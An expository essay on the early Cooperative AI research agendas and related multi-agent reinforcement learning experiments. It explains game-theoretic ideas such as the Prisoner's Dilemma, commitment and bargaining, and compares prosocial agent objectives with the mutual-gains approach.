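# Prosocial agents or mutual gains: what the founding Cooperative AI agendas of 2019–2021 wanted AI agents to aim at

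## Two aims for an AI agent that acts for someone

Cooperative AI is a field that studies how AI systems, people and organisations can reach outcomes that leave all of them better off, and what prevents them from doing so. It draws on machine learning, economics, political science and game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. The field took shape between 2019 and 2021, when researchers expected AI programs to drive cars, answer email and run errands for people. Such a program is an *agent*, and the person or organisation it acts for is its *principal*.

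When many principals have agents, those agents will have to deal with one another. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes et al., 2020) gives the example of a car in busy traffic that needs to cross several lanes. A second car would make room, but only if the first will keep moving and not stay in the second car's lane. The second car's designer could make it a *prosocial agent*, whose own objective gives some weight to the welfare of people other than its principal, so that it lets the first car in for the sake of the people inside. Or the designer could leave the second car serving its own passengers and look for a way for the first car to make a promise that the second can believe. On this *mutual-gains view*, agents keep their principals' preferences and become better at reaching outcomes that benefit everyone involved.

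The car gets across under either aim. The two aims lead to different behaviour when the other side does not return the favour, and the word "cooperative" tends to hide this difference. In March 2021 the Center on Long-Term Risk, a London research group that works on preventing suffering on an astronomical scale, described its plan in *CLR's work on multi-agent systems* as changing the design of powerful AI systems "to make them more cooperative", which fits both aims. In *Cooperative Agents*, a lesson from its course, the Cooperative AI Foundation tells students that creating cooperative agents was a goal from the beginning, and asks them to consider whether to train helpful biases into agents. That sounds closer to the prosocial aim, yet Dafoe and colleagues wrote that their field takes agents' preferences as given.

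### The texts and their dates

Three texts did the most to define the field, and the writing of two of them overlapped more than their publication dates suggest. Dafoe and colleagues, most of them then at the AI company DeepMind, finished a first draft of *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* in August 2019. They prepared the version that readers know, dated 15 December 2020, for a workshop at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference.

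*Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton, 2020) set out the Center on Long-Term Risk's research agenda. "Transformative" AI means AI that changes the world about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. The Center's website dates the agenda to January 2020, but Clifton began posting it in instalments on an online forum in mid-December 2019, and the Center's *Plans for 2021 & Review of 2020* places its publication at the end of 2019. The organisation did not yet have its present name. During 2020 it brought together work previously done by the Effective Altruism Foundation and the Foundational Research Institute.

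So *Open Problems* was drafted before the Center's agenda but made public after it. It is safest to read them as parallel efforts and not to treat differences between them as replies.

The commentary in *Nature*, "Cooperative AI: machines must learn to find common ground", followed in May 2021. Allan Dafoe, Yoram Bachrach, Kate Larson and Thore Graepel, who had also co-written *Open Problems*, wrote it with Gillian Hadfield and Eric Horvitz, who had not. The University of Waterloo summarized their aim as intelligence that can promote "mutually beneficial joint action" (*Kate Larson and her colleagues publish commentary in Nature*, 2021).

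In June 2020, Critch and Krueger published *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, which covers twenty-nine research directions that might lower the risk of human extinction from AI. Several of these are for settings with many AI systems and many people in charge of them. Dafoe and colleagues cite it in a footnote as an agenda "from the AI safety community" that is partly about cooperation.

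### Payoffs, equilibria and gains

A small game is enough to show how the two aims work. Two agents, Row and Column, each choose to cooperate (C) or defect (D) without seeing the other's choice. A *payoff* is a number for how good an outcome is for a party, and the payoffs here belong to the two principals. Dafoe and colleagues use these values, with Row's payoff first in each pair:

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
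|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 1, 1 | −0.5, 1.5 |
| **Row defects** | 1.5, −0.5 | 0, 0 |

This is the Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose Row's agent cares only about Row's payoff. If Column cooperates, Row gets 1 by cooperating and 1.5 by defecting. If Column defects, Row gets −0.5 by cooperating and 0 by defecting. Defecting is better in both cases, so game theorists call it the *dominant* choice. The same is true for Column, so both defect and each principal gets 0, when each would have got 1 if both had cooperated.

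Mutual defection is the game's only *Nash equilibrium*, a set of choices in which no player can gain by changing only their own. Moving to mutual cooperation would be a *Pareto improvement*, a change that leaves at least one party better off and nobody worse off. The Cooperative AI Foundation, in *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions*, uses the term "cooperation problem" for this sort of case, in which rational agents miss an outcome that would benefit them all.

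The Prisoner's Dilemma is also a *mixed-motive game*, since the principals' interests partly agree and partly conflict. Both prefer mutual cooperation (1, 1) to mutual defection (0, 0), but each would most like to defect alone. Such games lie between pure common interest, where whatever helps one party helps the other, and pure conflict, as in chess. Dafoe and colleagues point to a taxonomy of games with two players and two choices each. It contains 144 distinct games when only each player's ranking of the outcomes counts, and in the overwhelming majority the players have some interest in common.

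Pareto improvement is a modest standard, and it leaves a good deal open. Nobody can move from lone defection (1.5, −0.5) to mutual cooperation without making the defector worse off, so the standard does not rank those two outcomes. To rank everything one needs a *welfare function*, a rule that combines the parties' payoffs into one score. Adding the payoffs gives 2 for mutual cooperation, 1 for lone defection and 0 for mutual defection. Scoring each outcome by its worst-off party gives 1, −0.5 and 0. Both rules put mutual cooperation on top, but they disagree about whether it is worse for one party to exploit the other or for both to defect. (Clifton puts welfare functions to another use, in bargaining between AI systems.)

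### Changing what the agent wants

The simplest way to write down a prosocial agent is to give it the objective

u_own + w · u_other

where u_own is its principal's payoff, u_other is the other principal's payoff and w is the weight on the other. At w = 0 the agent is purely self-interested, and at w = 1 it counts both principals equally.

Row's agent now adds w times Column's payoff to Row's own. If Column cooperates, cooperating scores 1 + w and defecting scores 1.5 − 0.5w, so cooperating scores higher when w is more than 1/3. If Column defects, cooperating scores −0.5 + 1.5w and defecting scores 0, which gives the same threshold. Cooperation is therefore dominant when w is above 1/3. Two such agents will both cooperate, and their principals will get 1 each.

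The threshold is the same in both cases because cooperating always lowers one's own side's payoff by 0.5 and raises the other side's by 1.5. The agent cooperates when w is more than the loss divided by the gain. Clifton's version of the Prisoner's Dilemma has different payoffs (−1 each for mutual cooperation, −2 each for mutual defection, 0 for a lone defector and −3 for a lone cooperator). There the loss is 1 and the gain is 2, so w must be more than 1/2. An agent with w = 0.4 would therefore cooperate in the first game and defect in Clifton's.

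The weight needed for cooperation also depends on the units of the payoffs. If Column's principal reported the same preferences on a scale twice as large, Row's agent would cooperate at any weight of 1/6 or more. Rescaling a player's payoffs does not change the Nash equilibria or the Pareto improvements. A designer who wants a prosocial agent therefore has to decide how much one person's gain counts against another's, a question the mutual-gains view can mostly leave alone. The agent must also know what the other principal wants, and that principal may have reason to exaggerate.

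Goodwill isn't always enough for cooperation. In the Stag Hunt, another standard game, two hunters each get 1 if they hunt a stag together. A hunter who goes for the stag alone gets −1.2, and anyone who hunts hare gets 0. If Row expects Column to hunt hare, Row loses 1.2 by going for the stag and Column gains nothing, so no weight on Column's payoff makes it worthwhile. Two perfectly benevolent agents can therefore get stuck hunting hare. They need a way to communicate. Dafoe and colleagues note that if Row can say "Stag" and Column understands and believes it, Column will hunt stag, and Row will then do best by hunting stag too.

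### Changing what the agent can promise

Talk doesn't help in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because both players already know all the payoffs and a self-interested agent would defect whatever it had announced. Dafoe and colleagues instead consider a *conditional commitment*, in which one player binds itself to cooperate if and only if the other cooperates.

Suppose Row's agent does this and Column's agent knows it. Row will then match whatever Column does, so Column gets 1 by cooperating and 0 by defecting. A purely self-interested Column therefore cooperates, and both principals get 1. Neither agent's preferences have changed. Row still cares only about Row, and made the commitment because it raises Row's payoff from 0 to 1.

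For this kind of commitment to work, Row must be able to observe Column's actual choice, or hand the decision to something that can, because Row's choice depends on it. Row must also be unable to back out, because once Column has cooperated, Row would do better by defecting. Row therefore needs a *commitment device*, which is anything that binds a party to do what it said it would do, such as an enforceable contract or a reputation too valuable to lose. Column must also know about the commitment and believe it. Otherwise Column defects and both get 0.

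If each agent promises to cooperate if and only if the other does, they can keep their promises either by both cooperating or by both defecting. Work on agents that can read each other's program code deals with this problem. Clifton refers to this work, as do Dafoe and colleagues.

### Where the two aims come apart

The next table gives the results when each kind of agent meets different counterparts, with my principal's payoff first. The prosocial agent has w = 0.5. The conditional committer cares only about its own principal and can make its promise known in advance. The committed defector always defects.

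| My agent | Meets a self-interested agent | Meets a prosocial agent | Meets a committed defector |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Self-interested** | 0, 0 | 1.5, −0.5 | 0, 0 |
| **Prosocial** | −0.5, 1.5 | 1, 1 | −0.5, 1.5 |
| **Conditional committer** | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |

Against the committed defector, the prosocial agent's principal loses 0.5 and the conditional committer's principal loses nothing. For the people who would own prosocial agents, this is the plainest objection to them, though not quite a decisive one. Cooperating is still the better choice by the prosocial agent's own objective, with a score of −0.5 + 0.75 = 0.25, against 0 for defecting. The two principals' combined payoff is also higher, at 1 instead of 0. But all of that gain goes to the defector's principal, while the prosocial agent's principal ends up worse off.

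The problem reappears when each principal chooses between a self-interested agent and a prosocial one. If both pick prosocial agents, each principal gets 1, and if both pick self-interested agents, each gets 0. If only one picks a prosocial agent, that principal gets −0.5 and the other gets 1.5. These are the payoffs of the original Prisoner's Dilemma, so a principal who cares only about their own payoff has the same reason to refuse a prosocial agent as they had to defect. A company that built the agents on both sides, or a regulator who set one rule for all of them, would not face this difficulty and could require w to be above 1/3.

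The mutual-gains view also has a weakness, which appears in the middle column. When a self-interested agent meets a prosocial one, its principal gets 1.5 if it defects and only 1 if it makes the conditional commitment. A skilled dealmaker that cares about nobody else has no reason to offer a deal to someone it can exploit without penalty. Better cooperation skills let an agent reach mutual gains, but they don't make it prefer those gains to a larger one from exploiting someone.

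A designer can combine the two aims. A prosocial agent with w = 0.5 facing a self-interested counterpart scores 0.25 by cooperating unconditionally, but 1.5 if it can make the conditional commitment first, so it would want to make the commitment. The two aims then differ only in how much of the principal's payoff the agent should give up for a counterpart that no promise can persuade to cooperate.

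Some principals will want their agents to be generous. *Alignment* is the work of making an AI system's aims match what its principal intends, so an aligned agent will be prosocial if its principal is. The disagreement is about giving weight to others' interests when the principal did not ask for it. If a designer sets w at 0.5 for a principal who would have chosen 0, the agent is prosocial but, to that extent, misaligned.

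### Three meanings of "prosocial"

Part of the confusion in this literature is that people use "cooperative" to describe an agent's objective, an agent's behaviour and the purpose of a research field.

A prosocial *objective* gives other people's welfare some weight, like the w above. The term "prosocial agent" is useful only in this sense, because the designer decides the objective.

Prosocial *behaviour* is conduct that benefits others, whatever the motive. Dafoe and colleagues use the word this way when they describe social norms as reinforcing pro-social behaviour through informal sanctions. Someone who helps only to avoid being shunned by the neighbours is behaving prosocially, and so is the conditional committer when it cooperates. Conversely, an agent with w = 0.2 has a prosocial objective but defects in both versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma above. Dafoe and colleagues stretch the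 behavioural sense when they speak of "pro-social punishment" and of pro-social forms of competition, where conduct that hurts its immediate target is good for the wider group.

The purpose of a field is distinct from the aims of the agents it builds. Dafoe and colleagues explain that they preferred the name "Cooperative AI" to labels such as "multi-agent AI" or "game theory" because those do not convey the "pro-social bet motivating the field". The bet is that such research will be good for society. Researchers can make that bet while building only self-interested agents, much as a legal reformer can hope to help society by improving contract law without expecting the people who sign contracts to become any nicer. The phrase does not by itself show that Dafoe and colleagues want benevolent machines.

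### What to ask of each text

For each text, it helps to ask whose welfare counts, whether it treats preferences as fixed or as something to design, and what exactly it aims to change.

Dafoe and colleagues distinguish two perspectives on whose welfare counts. The aim is to achieve one participant's goals in the *individual perspective* and to improve the welfare of the whole population in the *planner perspective*. The choice between agents above looks quite different from each. Cooperation may also affect people outside the game. For example, two companies that agree to keep prices high are cooperating with each other at their customers' expense. A paper can support cooperation without making clear whether those customers count.

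Economists usually treat people's preferences as fixed because they have little choice, but whoever builds an AI agent partly decides what it wants. An author who takes an agent's preferences as given is therefore making a decision, perhaps for good reasons. Dafoe and colleagues largely leave shaping an agent's preferences to alignment research, which deals with the relation between one principal and one machine, and focus on relations between several principals. Clifton models parties that pursue their own ends, but also asks how designers might shape the way AI systems bargain.

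The things to change could be an agent's goals, skills or commitments, or the institutions around it. Raising w above 1/3 changes a goal. Learning to say "Stag" and have the other hunter understand it is a skill, and the conditional promise is a commitment. Institutions change the game the agents play. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, a fine of more than 0.5 for defecting makes cooperation dominant, because a defector gains at most 0.5 over cooperating. Repeating the game can also make cooperation the better choice. If the game goes on indefinitely and Column copies whatever Row did in the previous round, Row gains an extra 0.5 by defecting once but loses 1.5 in the next round, when it has to cooperate against a defecting Column to get Column to cooperate again. Row does better by cooperating throughout as long as it values the next round at more than a third of the present one. This threshold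 is also one third, but it applies to the weight Row puts on its own future, so Row need not care about Column at all.

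## How learning agents were made to cooperate before the agendas

Researchers had been trying out both aims on learning programs for more than two years before the Center on Long-Term Risk published its agenda. They used *reinforcement learning*, in which a program acts, receives a number called a reward, and adjusts its *policy* (the rule that chooses its actions based on what it observes) to collect more reward. The experimenter decides what earns reward. A self-interested agent's reward is the points it scores in a game, which stand in for the principal's payoff.

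Ordinary learners of this kind do badly in mixed-motive games. Each treats the other agents as a fixed part of its surroundings and improves its own score against them, and in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma two of them usually end up defecting. Some researchers responded by changing the reward so that an agent also gained or lost from what happened to other players. Others kept each agent's own score as its goal and looked for agents that reciprocate cooperation.

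### Prosocial rewards in the Stag Hunt

Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, asked whether a designer who controls only one of two agents can gain by making it care about the other. They gave the agent the reward

(1 − α) · R_own + α · R_other

An agent with α = 0 is selfish, and one with α = 0.5 counts both players equally, which is equivalent to setting w = 1 in the formula u_own + w · u_other. In general, w = α/(1 − α).

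The Stag Hunt that Dafoe and colleagues use shows why this might help. Each player gets 1 if both hunt stag, −1.2 for hunting stag alone, and 0 for hunting hare. Suppose Row's agent is selfish and thinks that Column will hunt stag with probability p. Its expected payoff is p − 1.2(1 − p), or 2.2p − 1.2, from hunting stag and 0 from hunting hare, so it hunts stag only if p is above 1.2/2.2, about 0.55.

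When w = 1, hunting stag is worth 2 if Column also hunts stag and −1.2 if not, which averages 3.2p − 1.2. Hunting hare is now worth −1.2p, because Row's agent also counts the 1.2 that Column loses by hunting stag alone. Stag is better when 4.4p > 1.2, which means p is above about 0.27. For any w the threshold is about 0.55/(1 + w), which falls as w grows but never reaches zero.

Learners act on their beliefs and then revise them. If both agents start above their thresholds, each sees the other hunt stag, grows more confident and keeps hunting stag. If both start below, they settle on hare. Peysakhovich and Lerer proved that raising either agent's α widens the range of starting beliefs that lead both to hunt stag. They also proved that if one agent's α is high enough, learning settles only on mutual stag hunting. With the payoffs above, this requires α = 1, which describes an agent with no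 regard for its own principal. They were wary of values that high because such an agent may learn a policy that is bad for itself and wasteful overall, and they ran their experiments with α at 0 and 0.5.

Unlike the Prisoner's Dilemma, this gives a selfish principal a reason to want a prosocial agent. The agent's concern for its partner makes it bolder, the partner learns to join in, and the principal gets a payoff of 1 instead of 0.

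The experiments gave the idea mixed support. In a simple two-player Stag Hunt, one prosocial agent helped almost as much as two. Peysakhovich and Lerer then built games on a five-by-five grid. A single prosocial agent helped in a game where a plant gives 1 point to whoever picks it young, but 2 points to both players if either picks it ripe. It did little in a grid version of the Stag Hunt, where the stag chases the nearest agent and usually gores it before the partner happens to arrive. With five players, making the central agent prosocial was effective when the others interacted only with that agent, but much less so when everyone interacted with everyone. In a game where the lowest effort among five players determines the result, coordination stayed poor even when all five were prosocial.

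Peysakhovich and Lerer also warned that a partner may exploit a prosocial agent in a social dilemma, and that a selfish agent gets a higher reward than a prosocial one when its partner does not adapt.

### Inequity aversion

Caring about others' payoffs need not mean adding them to one's own. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, took up a formula that the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt had published in 1999 as a model of human fairness. Each player's reward becomes

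own reward − envy × (how far the others are ahead, on average) − guilt × (how far the others are behind, on average)

where "envy" and "guilt" are fixed numbers, and a player who is not ahead counts as zero in the first average, as does a player who is not behind in the second. In the Prisoner's Dilemma of the previous section, a lone defector gets 1.5 and the victim −0.5, a gap of 2. A guilt of more than 0.25 therefore makes lone defection worse than mutual cooperation. Envy makes cooperating with a defector even less attractive than before. An agent with both will cooperate with a cooperator and defect against a defector, so the formula has turned the Prisoner's Dilemma into a Stag Hunt. An agent with a fixed w above 1/3 cooperates with both.

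Hughes and colleagues tested the formula on groups of five agents in two video games where each apple is worth 1 point. In *Cleanup*, apples stop growing unless an agent leaves the orchard to clear waste from the water supply. In *Harvest*, apples grow back faster when more apples are nearby, and a patch stripped bare never recovers. An agent can also fine another, which takes 50 points from the target and 1 from the agent imposing the fine. Since agents earn points at different moments, the formula compares running totals in which older rewards count for less. The best results came with envy at 5 and guilt at 0.05.

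Ordinary learners failed in both games. In Cleanup, groups of five guilt-prone agents learned to have two members clean regularly, and the group earned a lot. Envy did not help there. In Harvest, guilt helped only a little, but one envious agent out of five was enough to preserve the apples, because it fined the over-eaters. The fines cancelled a large share of the group's gains. The envious agent is also hard to call "prosocial", since its objective counts others' gains as a loss whenever it is behind them.

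Guilt and envy helped largely because they penalized agents immediately. Overharvesting does its damage later, which makes it hard for a learner to connect the act with the loss. When the experimenters delayed the penalty, the benefit disappeared. Hughes and colleagues conceded that their guilt-prone agents were "quite exploitable", since cooperation through guilt needed nearly everyone to feel it.

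They had also considered rewarding every agent with the group's total reward, but rejected this because it would have assumed the altruism whose emergence they wanted to explain, and because in realistic settings an agent may not have access to everyone's rewards.

### Mixing selfish and altruistic agents

McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, asked what happens when agents differ in how much they care. They used a measure from psychology, *Social Value Orientation*, which expresses a preferred division of rewards as an angle. At 0° an agent wants everything for itself, at 45° it wants its own reward to equal the average of the others', and at 90° it wants everything to go to the others. The actual angle is the arctangent of the others' average reward divided by the agent's own. The agent's reward is then

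own reward − s × |preferred angle − actual angle|

where s sets how strongly the preference counts. McKee and colleagues chose s separately for each game, by testing which value worked best for populations of pure altruists.

They trained populations of 30 agents, drawing five at a time to play Cleanup or *HarvestPatch*, a version of Harvest with separate patches of apples. For each game they trained eighty mixed populations and twelve uniform ones, four at each of the three angles. The table gives the average total reward and an equality score that is 1 when all agents receive the same reward.

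| Population | HarvestPatch: total | HarvestPatch: equality | Cleanup: total | Cleanup: equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at 0° | 587.6 | 0.90 | −9.9 | 0.16 |
| All at 45° | 665.9 | 0.97 | 1.1 | 0.54 |
| All at 90° | 1552.7 | 0.29 | 563.8 | 0.41 |
| Mixed, averaging 75° | 1167.9 | 0.76 | 1938.5 | 0.87 |

Even-handed agents at 45° earned almost nothing in Cleanup. Pure altruists earned much more, but a few agents received most of the reward while the rest did the work. Mixed populations with a high average angle spread the rewards better, and in Cleanup they also earned by far the most. Individual results varied widely (the standard deviation of the 1938.5 figure is 560.6), so the ranking is more reliable than the exact size of the differences. On this evidence, a regulator who required the same generous objective in every agent could get a large total reward that is divided very unequally.

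*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* takes agents' preferences as given, but four of the eight people who wrote it had recently published research on changing them. Edward Hughes, Kevin McKee, Joel Leibo and Thore Graepel had worked on the inequity-aversion experiments, and all but Graepel had also worked on the mixed populations. These experiments were partly meant to study human cooperation, though McKee and colleagues also thought that social preferences could help agents adapt to people.

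### Tit-for-tat for games without a "cooperate" button

*Tit-for-tat*, the strategy from the previous section that cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move, works in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma because every move is clearly either cooperation or defection. In a video game, cooperating takes a long series of movements, and no single movement is labelled as either.

Lerer and Peysakhovich (2017), in *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, built an agent for such games, which they called approximate Markov tit-for-tat. It works as follows:

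1. Before the game, the designers train two policies by having copies of the program play each other. For the selfish policy each copy receives its own reward, and for the cooperative policy each receives the sum of both rewards.
2. During the game, the agent starts with the cooperative policy. Whenever its partner departs from what that policy would have done, the agent simulates the rest of the game from both actions and estimates how much the partner gained by the departure.
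3. The agent adds up these gains. While the total stays below a threshold, it keeps cooperating.
4. When the total passes the threshold, the agent plays the selfish policy for just long enough that the partner loses more than it had gained. Then it returns to cooperation.

They tested it in *Coins*, where two players walk around a grid on which red and blue coins appear. A player gains 1 point for taking any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2. Two tit-for-tat agents scored 63 each, compared with 68 for two unconditional cooperators and 2 for two selfish agents. Against a selfish agent, the unconditional cooperator scored 58 points less than another selfish agent would have, and the tit-for-tat agent only 16 less. A partner of the tit-for-tat agent did 33 points better by cooperating than by cheating, while a partner of the unconditional cooperator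 did 41 points better by cheating.

An agent that permanently stopped cooperating after its partner's first unexpected move did no better than a selfish one, because it mistook harmless differences in play for cheating. The tit-for-tat agent avoids that mistake by measuring what its partner gained. Lerer and Peysakhovich also froze the tit-for-tat agent and let a new selfish learner train against it. The learner came to cooperate, and both earned more than two selfish agents would have.

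The designers still use prosocial rewards to train this agent's cooperative policy, setting w = 1. The sum of rewards defines cooperation, and the switching rule protects the agent's own interests. Lerer and Peysakhovich considered the sum a natural choice in symmetric games and noted that designers could substitute another objective, an idea that the Center on Long-Term Risk's agenda later generalised.

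### Judging a partner by results

The tit-for-tat agent has to see what its partner does and run costly simulations. Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Consequentialist conditional cooperation in social dilemmas with imperfect information*, replaced all that with a look at the agent's own earnings. The agent cooperates as long as its average reward stays above a threshold, and otherwise plays the selfish policy. The threshold is

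(1 − a) × (reward when both cooperate) + a × (reward when only I cooperate)

where a, between 0 and 1, is the agent's leniency. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, those two rewards are 1 and −0.5, so with a = 0.2 the agent cooperates while it averages more than 0.7. Peysakhovich and Lerer proved that, in games whose long-run average rewards do not depend on the starting point, a partner who always cooperates gets the full cooperative reward in the long run. A partner who holds the agent's average below the threshold ends up with no more than mutual defection pays.

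One of their test games was *Fishery*, in which two agents on opposite sides of a lake cannot see each other. A young fish is worth 1 point, but it matures as it swims across and is then worth 3, so an agent cooperates by leaving young fish for the other to catch. The agents cooperated with cooperators and soon stopped losing to defectors.

The method is weak where luck is involved, because an agent that reacts only after it is harmed can detect cheating too late. In a version of the video game Pong, scoring earns a player 1 point and takes 2 from the opponent, so the players do best together if neither scores. The simple agent did about as well in this game as the tit-for-tat agent. The experimenters then gave each goal a one-in-ten chance of taking 20 points from the opponent, which leaves the average loss unchanged. In games of 1,000 steps, a partner did 5.7 points better by cheating the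 simple agent than by cooperating with it. A partner still gained nothing by cheating the tit-for-tat agent.

### Learning with an eye to the other's learning

The designers of both these agents wrote the reciprocity in by hand. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017) wanted it to come from self-interest alone, using the method they call LOLA, after their paper's title, *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*.

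Write θ₁ and θ₂ for the numbers that determine the two agents' policies, and V₁(θ₁, θ₂) for the first agent's expected total reward. An ordinary learner changes θ₁ in whatever direction raises V₁, with θ₂ held fixed. A LOLA learner instead tries to raise

V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), where Δθ₂ = η · ∇V₂

Here Δθ₂ is the step the other agent is about to take to improve its own reward V₂, ∇V₂ is the direction in θ₂ that raises V₂ fastest, and η is the step size. That direction depends on θ₁, so the first agent can change its own behaviour to steer what the other learns next. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, if the first agent answers defection with defection and cooperation with cooperation, the other agent's next step leads towards cooperation, which benefits the first agent.

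Foerster and colleagues used the same payoffs that Clifton later used, with each player getting −1 per round for mutual cooperation and −2 for mutual defection. Over 50 training runs, pairs of LOLA agents played tit-for-tat 81% of the time and averaged −1.06, while pairs of ordinary learners played it 20.8% of the time and averaged −1.98. In Coins, LOLA agents took coins of their own colour about 80% of the time when they could read the other agent's exact policy, and about 60% when they had to estimate it from the other agent's behaviour.

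Foerster and colleagues also paired different kinds of learners in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The table shows each agent's average reward per round, with my agent's first.

| My agent | Meets an ordinary learner | Meets a LOLA learner |
|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary learner** | −1.99, −1.99 | −1.54, −1.28 |
| **LOLA learner** | −1.28, −1.54 | −1.04, −1.04 |

A principal who cares only about their own payoff does better with LOLA, whatever the other side uses. Unlike the choice between selfish and prosocial agents, the choice between these learners does not reproduce the Prisoner's Dilemma. This is good evidence for the mutual-gains view, at least in a game this small.

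But LOLA also takes the larger share when it meets an ordinary learner, and Foerster and colleagues expected that somebody would find ways to exploit LOLA in turn. Its look-ahead treats the other side as an ordinary learner. *COLA* (2022), a later paper on the method, calls the resulting behaviour "arrogant", because each LOLA agent acts as if it can shape its opponent without having to adapt in return.

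### Language-model agents

Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, found that ordinary reinforcement learning on each agent's own reward made several language models greedy in all three games they tried, despite the cooperative habits the models had picked up from human text and later training. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, set to low thinking effort, instead cooperated so readily that greedy agents exploited it. The researchers' remedy was Advantage Alignment, a successor to LOLA that needs less computation. It pushes an agent to help its partner when the agent has been doing well and to hurt the partner when the agent has been doing badly. Agents trained this way earned more together and still resisted exploitation, though the training needs access to both sides' rewards. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) reports that language-model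 agents can influence one another's learning through interaction alone, and tests this both for encouraging cooperation and for gaining a one-sided advantage.

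## The Center on Long-Term Risk agenda: avoiding conflict between self-interested parties

Clifton considers states, companies or machines with transformative AI, for whom a breakdown in cooperation could be catastrophic, whereas the learning agents in the 2017 and 2018 experiments lost only a few coins or fish. The agenda aims to prevent *cooperation failures*, defined broadly as potentially catastrophic inefficiencies in interactions among such actors. The term covers destructive conflict, coercion, and social dilemmas (games like the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Stag Hunt) that destroy value over long periods. People using narrow but powerful AI tools could fail in the same ways as autonomous machines.

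Coercion fits this definition awkwardly. Carrying out a threat harms the target and uses up the extortionist's resources, so both would have been better off without it. But when the target gives in, the outcome is Pareto efficient, because reversing the concession would make the extortionist worse off. Clifton lists coercion in general as a cooperation failure, but argues only that carrying out threats is inefficient.

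### An altruistic motive

In the preface to the agenda, dated 13 December 2019, the Center on Long-Term Risk described its goal as reducing *s-risks*, or risks of astronomical suffering. These might arise from malevolence, accident or conflict, and the Center considered conflict one of the most important and neglected sources. It was especially worried about powerful AI agents, or people assisted by AI, making threats against "altruistic values".

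This worry arises because a threatener targets whatever the victim cares about. An extortionist would threaten a selfish party's property or life, but can extort a party that cares about the welfare of others by threatening to make them suffer, and may carry out the threat if the party doesn't give in. On this reasoning, people can blackmail an agent that cares about everyone by threatening anyone.

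The Center's motive is altruistic, but the agents in Clifton's models pursue their own ends or those of the humans who oversee them. Nobody has to share the Center's ethics to benefit from a peaceful settlement.

A reader of the preface asked whether the focus on s-risks changed the technical goals, since this was hard to tell from the agenda's headings. The reader also noted that starting from a particular ethical view could exclude possible allies, such as an AI developer who eats meat and would like factory farming to spread into space. Clifton replied that the motive affects which problems come first and might make some dangers more salient, such as "near misses", in which an attempt to align AI with human values goes slightly wrong with very bad results. But Clifton had tried to choose research that people without this motive would also value.

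A writer for the *Alignment Newsletter*, a digest of AI safety research, was less convinced. The writer thought the agenda made sense for people who think s-risks far outweigh human extinction. Everyone else would do better to work on the risk from AI systems that don't care about people, which seemed both more likely and easier to address by technical means. Another reader objected that parts of the agenda also apply to those systems, because many safety proposals keep a human in the loop, and it then matters when people believe a machine's commitments. The newsletter writer still did not recommend working on those parts, but revised the review to add that the agenda might be quite important for strategy research.

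Clifton's reply holds up for the bargaining models, at least. None of them depends on the view that suffering matters more than other things.

### Why rational parties fight

War destroys things, so the two sides have less to divide afterwards than they had before. Both could do better by agreeing in advance on a division and keeping what the war would have destroyed. To explain why rational parties might fight anyway, Clifton turns to the political scientist James Fearon and takes three explanations from Fearon's *Rationalist explanations for war* (1995):

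- **Commitment:** the parties cannot make believable promises to keep to a settlement.
- **Private information:** each side knows things about its own strength that the other does not, and can gain by misrepresenting them.
- **Indivisible stakes:** the parties cannot divide what they are fighting over or compensate whoever goes without it.

Clifton sets indivisible stakes aside with an example based on Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006). Two countries, Row and Column, dispute a territory that they can't divide and that is worth 10 to each. Row would win a war with probability 0.6, and war costs each side 2. If they fight, Row expects 0.6 × 10 − 2 = 4 and Column expects 0.4 × 10 − 2 = 2.

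If both countries trust a computer simulation of the war, which Row wins in 60% of runs, they can run it once and give the whole territory to the winner. Row then expects 6 and Column expects 4, so each saves the 2 it would have lost by fighting. The countries don't need to divide the territory, because the simulation gives each a chance of getting all of it.

Fearon had already given this explanation less weight. According to *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, he reasoned that most conflicts involve several issues, which leaves room for compromise, and that the parties can always draw lots. His abstract narrows the explanations to "essentially just two mechanisms", private information and commitment problems.

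After the simulation, the loser would rather fight than accept the result unless something binds it. Losing leaves it with nothing, while attacking would give it an expected payoff of 4 if it is Row or 2 if it is Column. Clifton's payoff table for the simulated conflict leaves out the option of a real war, so it does not show this problem. Powell concludes that indivisible stakes are really a commitment problem, because there is always an agreement that both sides prefer to fighting and the difficulty is getting them to keep it.

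Commitment can fail even when the parties can divide the territory. In the example, any division that gives Row between 4 and 8 is better for both than war. But suppose Row is growing stronger and will win with probability 0.9 next year. Column would then expect 1 − 2 = −1 from fighting, so it would rather give up everything. If all that matters is who holds the territory in the end, Column does better to fight now, for an expected 2, than to wait and get 0. Row would promise Column a lasting share of 3, which would leave Row with 7 instead of the 4 it expects from war today, but next year Row will have no reason to keep the promise. Powell finds that large, rapid shifts in power can cause several kinds of war in this way. A sudden jump in one side's AI capabilities could be such a shift.

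Private information can also leave two countries with no settlement that both would accept. Suppose Row and Column are both secretly strong. Because each thinks the other might be weak, Row expects to win a war with probability 0.8 and Column with probability 0.7. If war costs each side 2, Row will accept no less than 6 and Column no less than 5, but there is only 10 to divide. If war cost each side 3, they would accept 5 and 4, and a settlement could satisfy both. Clifton reports a general result by the political scientists Mark Fey and Kristopher Ramsay that covers this case. When the costs of war are known, a settlement that always keeps the peace exists only if those costs are large enough, because it has to satisfy both sides even when each is as strong as it could be.

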